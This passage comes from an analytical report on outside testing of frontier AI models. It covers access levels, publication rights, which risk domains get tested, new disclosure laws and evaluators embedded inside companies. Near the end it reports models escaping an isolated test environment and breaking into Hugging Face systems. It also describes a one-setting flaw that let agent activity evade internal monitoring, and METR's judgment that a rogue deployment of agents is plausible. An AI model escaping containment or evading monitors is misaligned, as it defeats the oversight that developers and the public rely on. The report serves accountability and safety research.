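The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than companies such as Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, for which the researchers had to gather the information. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, began a role at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. A colleague reviewed his contributions.

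### Why Anthropic's results differ

Anthropic came first in SaferAI's ratings. In the Transparency Index, it satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, as well as others that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions covered its bug bounty and its policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic also received the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report, but the institute's reviewers noted that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" in risk assessment.

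The difference comes from what each tracker measured. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-, partly because it provides for outsiders to check whether the company follows its own procedures and to review its risk reports, neither of which involves testing a model. The reviewers found one named outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7 and five for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though OpenAI's framework got only a C+.

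The complaint about audits may be slightly unfair, because METR had reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025. The Future of Life Institute still listed no independent review for any company that December. Its indicator covers reviews of tests on the current flagship model, so METR's review of a company-wide risk report probably didn't count.

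## What an outside test of a domain establishes, and who chose the domain

An outside firm's test of a model's hacking ability is an independent check on the company's claims about that ability only if the firm chose its own questions, had enough access and time, tested a version close to the released one, could publish its findings, and finished while a bad result could still change the company's plans. Most readers will infer that such a check took place when a company reports in a system card that its new model gives hackers little help and that an outside firm tested its hacking ability.

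Even a test that meets all these conditions may leave the company's own work unchecked. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods, from "confirmation", in which they examine how the company ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow. Almost all the outside tests in the cards are robustness assessments. For example, Pattern Labs and OpenAI used different challenges and both found that o3 had limited hacking ability. Their agreement makes OpenAI's conclusion more believable, but it can't show whether OpenAI ran its own tests properly.

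### Who chooses the questions

Outside testers mostly choose their own methods. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, and Google also let its testers design their own tests. This independence matters because the choice of method can change a result considerably.

Developers have more control over which domain is tested. A firm that a developer invites to test a model's hacking ability has little reason to examine how the model talks to a suicidal user. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers typically grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence a test's timing, scope and publication. They may also interpret the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the outside testers chose the questions, but Google's experts rated the severity of what they found.

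### Access and time

The Future of Life Institute collected the terms of outside testing for five releases in 2025, mostly from the companies' survey answers.

| Release | Longest continuous access | Deepest access | Publishing pre-release findings | Finished before broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–3 weeks | Helpful-only model | With OpenAI's approval | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–5 weeks | Safety filters off | Google wrote the reports | Not stated |
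| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Not stated | After company review | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only model | After company review | Yes |
| GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only model | Without approval, once the model is out | Yes, for some tests |

A company's promise to publish an outside tester's report proves little without a named tester and a result. In mid-2025 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had committed in advance to print an independent report in its model card without redactions, the most generous option on the institute's form. The institute's evidence from that summer lists no outside test for Zhipu.

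The same form listed two levels of access deeper than any in the table: an interface for retraining the model without safety checks, and direct access to its internal workings. No company reported giving either to a pre-release tester.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three kinds. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, testers can examine everything and retrain the model. Access to a helpful-only model counts as black-box, so no release in the table is known to have given testers more than black-box access.

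Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where the tester misses a dangerous ability the model has. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who collects 100 answers has a 99% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the model's probabilities could estimate how likely that answer is without seeing it. Retraining the model can also bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss.

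A short black-box test is therefore much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If outsiders get a working attack out of a model in two weeks, the finding holds however short the test was, but finding nothing mainly shows that any danger was not easy to find. Yet companies usually cite outside tests to support a claim that risk is low.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving testers deep access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a leak from such a tester could show attackers how to get around safeguards, and that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. One tester, METR, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believed that they had reached no sensitive information.

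A simpler request is for more time. Charnock and colleagues point out that this lets testers design new tests for a model, fix faults and rerun the tests. Yet the British institute had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the longest period Google gave testers fell from 3–5 weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2–3 weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### From the tested version to the released one

The testers of GPT-5 and Grok 4 eventually had access to a launch candidate or the released version, but the testers of Sonnet 4.5 had only pre-release snapshots. Anthropic tried to reproduce the Sonnet 4.5 testers' first findings and compared the snapshots with the final model.

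The outside testers examined a snapshot of the model, and Anthropic's own tests established that the released model behaved similarly. This is a sensible way to deal with a model that is still changing, but a reader who doubts Anthropic's testing has no independent evidence that the outside findings apply to the released model.

### The right to publish

OpenAI lets anyone who tests a released model publish without permission, but testers need its approval to publish findings from pre-release testing. OpenAI also makes the final decision on what goes into the system card.

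The contract extracts OpenAI published show how far the approval right extends. Under one, a model's output is confidential if the public doesn't have that version on the day the tester wants to publish. Results from an early checkpoint therefore stay confidential after the model launches, because the public never receives that checkpoint. Another extract ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, but by then the results are mostly of historical interest.

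OpenAI argues that non-disclosure agreements let it share private information with testers, and that reviewing testers' accounts before publication protects confidentiality and accuracy. No payment depends on what a tester finds. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published longer accounts after this review.

But these reasons would also support a narrower right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that a developer be able to remove only defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether any removal affected the conclusions. A company with a general right of approval can block a finding for any reason, and a reader can't tell whether a tester found nothing or was not allowed to publish.

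Google's terms are at least as restrictive. It pays its testers, and it told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it vets their independence, that payment does not depend on their conclusions, and that it has the final say over its model cards. Anthropic lets testers publish after it reviews their work and redacts material if it chooses. For Claude Opus 4, it also promised to give the British and American institutes a minimally redacted copy of its internal capabilities report, which is more background than most testers are known to have received.

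### Whether a finding can change the release

Outside findings change models and safeguards. The government institutes' attacks led Anthropic to restructure part of its protection against jailbreaks, and OpenAI fixed several of the faults outsiders found in GPT-5. The published record for these releases does not show that the findings delayed a launch.

Outside tests often come too late to affect the company's own use of the model, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes broad. The delay matters little for a question such as whether the public could get help with a weapon, but much more for sabotage, because the model may already be writing code inside the company.

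In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A test that ended just before public launch would have come too late to prevent this.

### Reviews of the companies' own tests

The most direct way to check a company's claim is to examine its evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) checked whether each company had commissioned independent experts to verify its dangerous-capability tests and assess their quality and interpretation. It recorded "None" for all seven companies. In July 2026 the institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for all nine. Both entries reflect only public information, so they could have missed a private review.

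METR's work for Anthropic comes closest to an exception. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report, a draft internal review, samples of raw data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below Anthropic's next autonomy threshold. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the report or the work behind it.

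An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 would reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, since a model might act on them with almost no reasoning, but it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR also publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions and found them justified on balance, so readers didn't have to rely only on Anthropic's judgment about what to leave out.

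In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the original and a revised version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Two more reviews followed in the autumn. The institute's 2026 entry for Anthropic concerned Opus 4.7, which may be why it doesn't list the earlier reviews.

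These reviews support Anthropic's claims about sabotage and automated research more strongly than a robustness test could, but they provide no support for its claims about biological weapons. METR also reviewed OpenAI's biology and cyberattack methods for gpt-oss, but METR's list of its work includes no similar review of those domains for any release in the sample.

### Why outsiders tested some domains more than others

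Outside testers covered cyberattack in at least 11 of the 27 releases and safeguards in only five. Four explanations could account for such differences, and each fits part of the record.

Companies' safety frameworks seem to explain only some of their choices about which risks outsiders tested. They may explain why tests of GPT-5's safeguards concentrated on biology, where OpenAI had classed the model as "High", and why Google added outside tests of manipulation as its framework expanded. But outsiders ran all the scheming tests for o3, although OpenAI's framework treats sandbagging as a research subject rather than one of its main tracked risks. Anthropic had formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous research, yet Sonnet 4.5's only documented outside tests concerned scheming. No outsider measured persuasion in GPT-4o, even though it was the framework category with the highest risk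 rating.

The order of events also fits this explanation poorly. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for self-replication in early 2023, before it described the basic components of a safety framework that September. Early testers' interests may have shaped the frameworks as much as the frameworks shaped later tests.

A shortage of specialists would produce a different pattern, in which the same few organisations recur and a domain gets tested when one of them is free. The same organisations do recur, with Apollo testing for scheming, METR for autonomy, SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking. The Frontier Model Forum also says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. New funding may be easing the shortage, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

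A shortage of outside testers can't explain why societal harms get so little coverage, though. Independent researchers publish a great deal on bias and harmful content, but developers seldom invite them to test models before release. A shortage also can't explain why Meta went from no documented testers for Llama 4 to eight for Muse Spark in a year, since Apollo, SecureBio, Deloitte and Irregular were all testing other companies' models by the spring of 2025.

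Secrecy explains some government testing. The Forum considers outside help especially useful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the necessary data, and the American nuclear agency's partnership with Anthropic is a clear example. But secrecy is a better explanation of which results readers can see than of which domains outsiders tested. If it determined the domains, government bodies should concentrate on weapons and hacking, yet the British institute also tested Claude for sabotage and published its methods, while private firms publish findings on biology and hacking. Secrecy does help explain the missing findings on o3's biological risks and Opus 4's hacking ability.

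The remaining explanation is that developers choose which domains outsiders test. Their frameworks leave them free to do so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* documents that Anthropic and Google promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and that OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". If developers choose, we should expect large differences between companies with access to the same testers, and between one company's successive models, and both occur. For example, outsiders tested Claude Opus 4 in five domains and Sonnet 4.5, four months later, in one.

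This explanation is weak because it could fit almost any pattern. The record doesn't support a more testable version, that companies as a general rule keep outsiders away from subjects where the results might embarrass them. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Opus 4, and Google published an unfavourable finding on deception. Testers also choose what to cover. METR dropped sabotage from its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it thought a convincing answer might require deeper cooperation.

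The four explanations probably all apply. Frameworks and the supply of specialists determine which tests are readily available, the developer decides which of them to use for a given release, and secrecy limits what the public learns. The developer's decision matters most in explaining why some domains had no outside test, because a company can have its own staff test a domain even when a qualified outside tester exists.

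### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 and the matching disclosure rules in New York and Illinois let the developer decide which domains outsiders test. The rules cover only disclosure of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They do not require a developer to use outside evaluators, and they do not list domains to test.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from January 2028, to hire an auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor receives unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An audit could reveal that a company broke its own testing rules, but the company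 still writes those rules.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to prescribing the domains. It requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Bias and emotional dependence are not on the list. Independent evaluators must take part, with limited exceptions. Google's outside testers covered the same four risks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the code may not be the reason, because Google's own framework lists similar risks.

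Under the code, evaluators should also get adequate time, computing power and information, and "appropriate" access, which could include a model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate", which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They think black-box access with minimal information matches best practice. If they are right, much of what companies did in 2025 would already meet the lowest of these standards.

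### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded assessment avoids some of the limits of testing a model through an external interface. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester with access only to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

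The findings also contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which draws on models and private information from several companies. METR examined whether AI agents inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged this plausible.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a separate three-week exercise, published in October, one employee from each organisation attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found more vulnerabilities.

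An evaluator who works inside a company is not necessarily independent of it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these exercises voluntarily, and each exercise covered a narrow part of the company's operations. Both chief executives have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case as a continuing arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious concerns to the board. It concentrates on monitoring, security controls and alignment, so a company could adopt all its recommendations and still leave the testing of biological risks or societal harms to its own staff.
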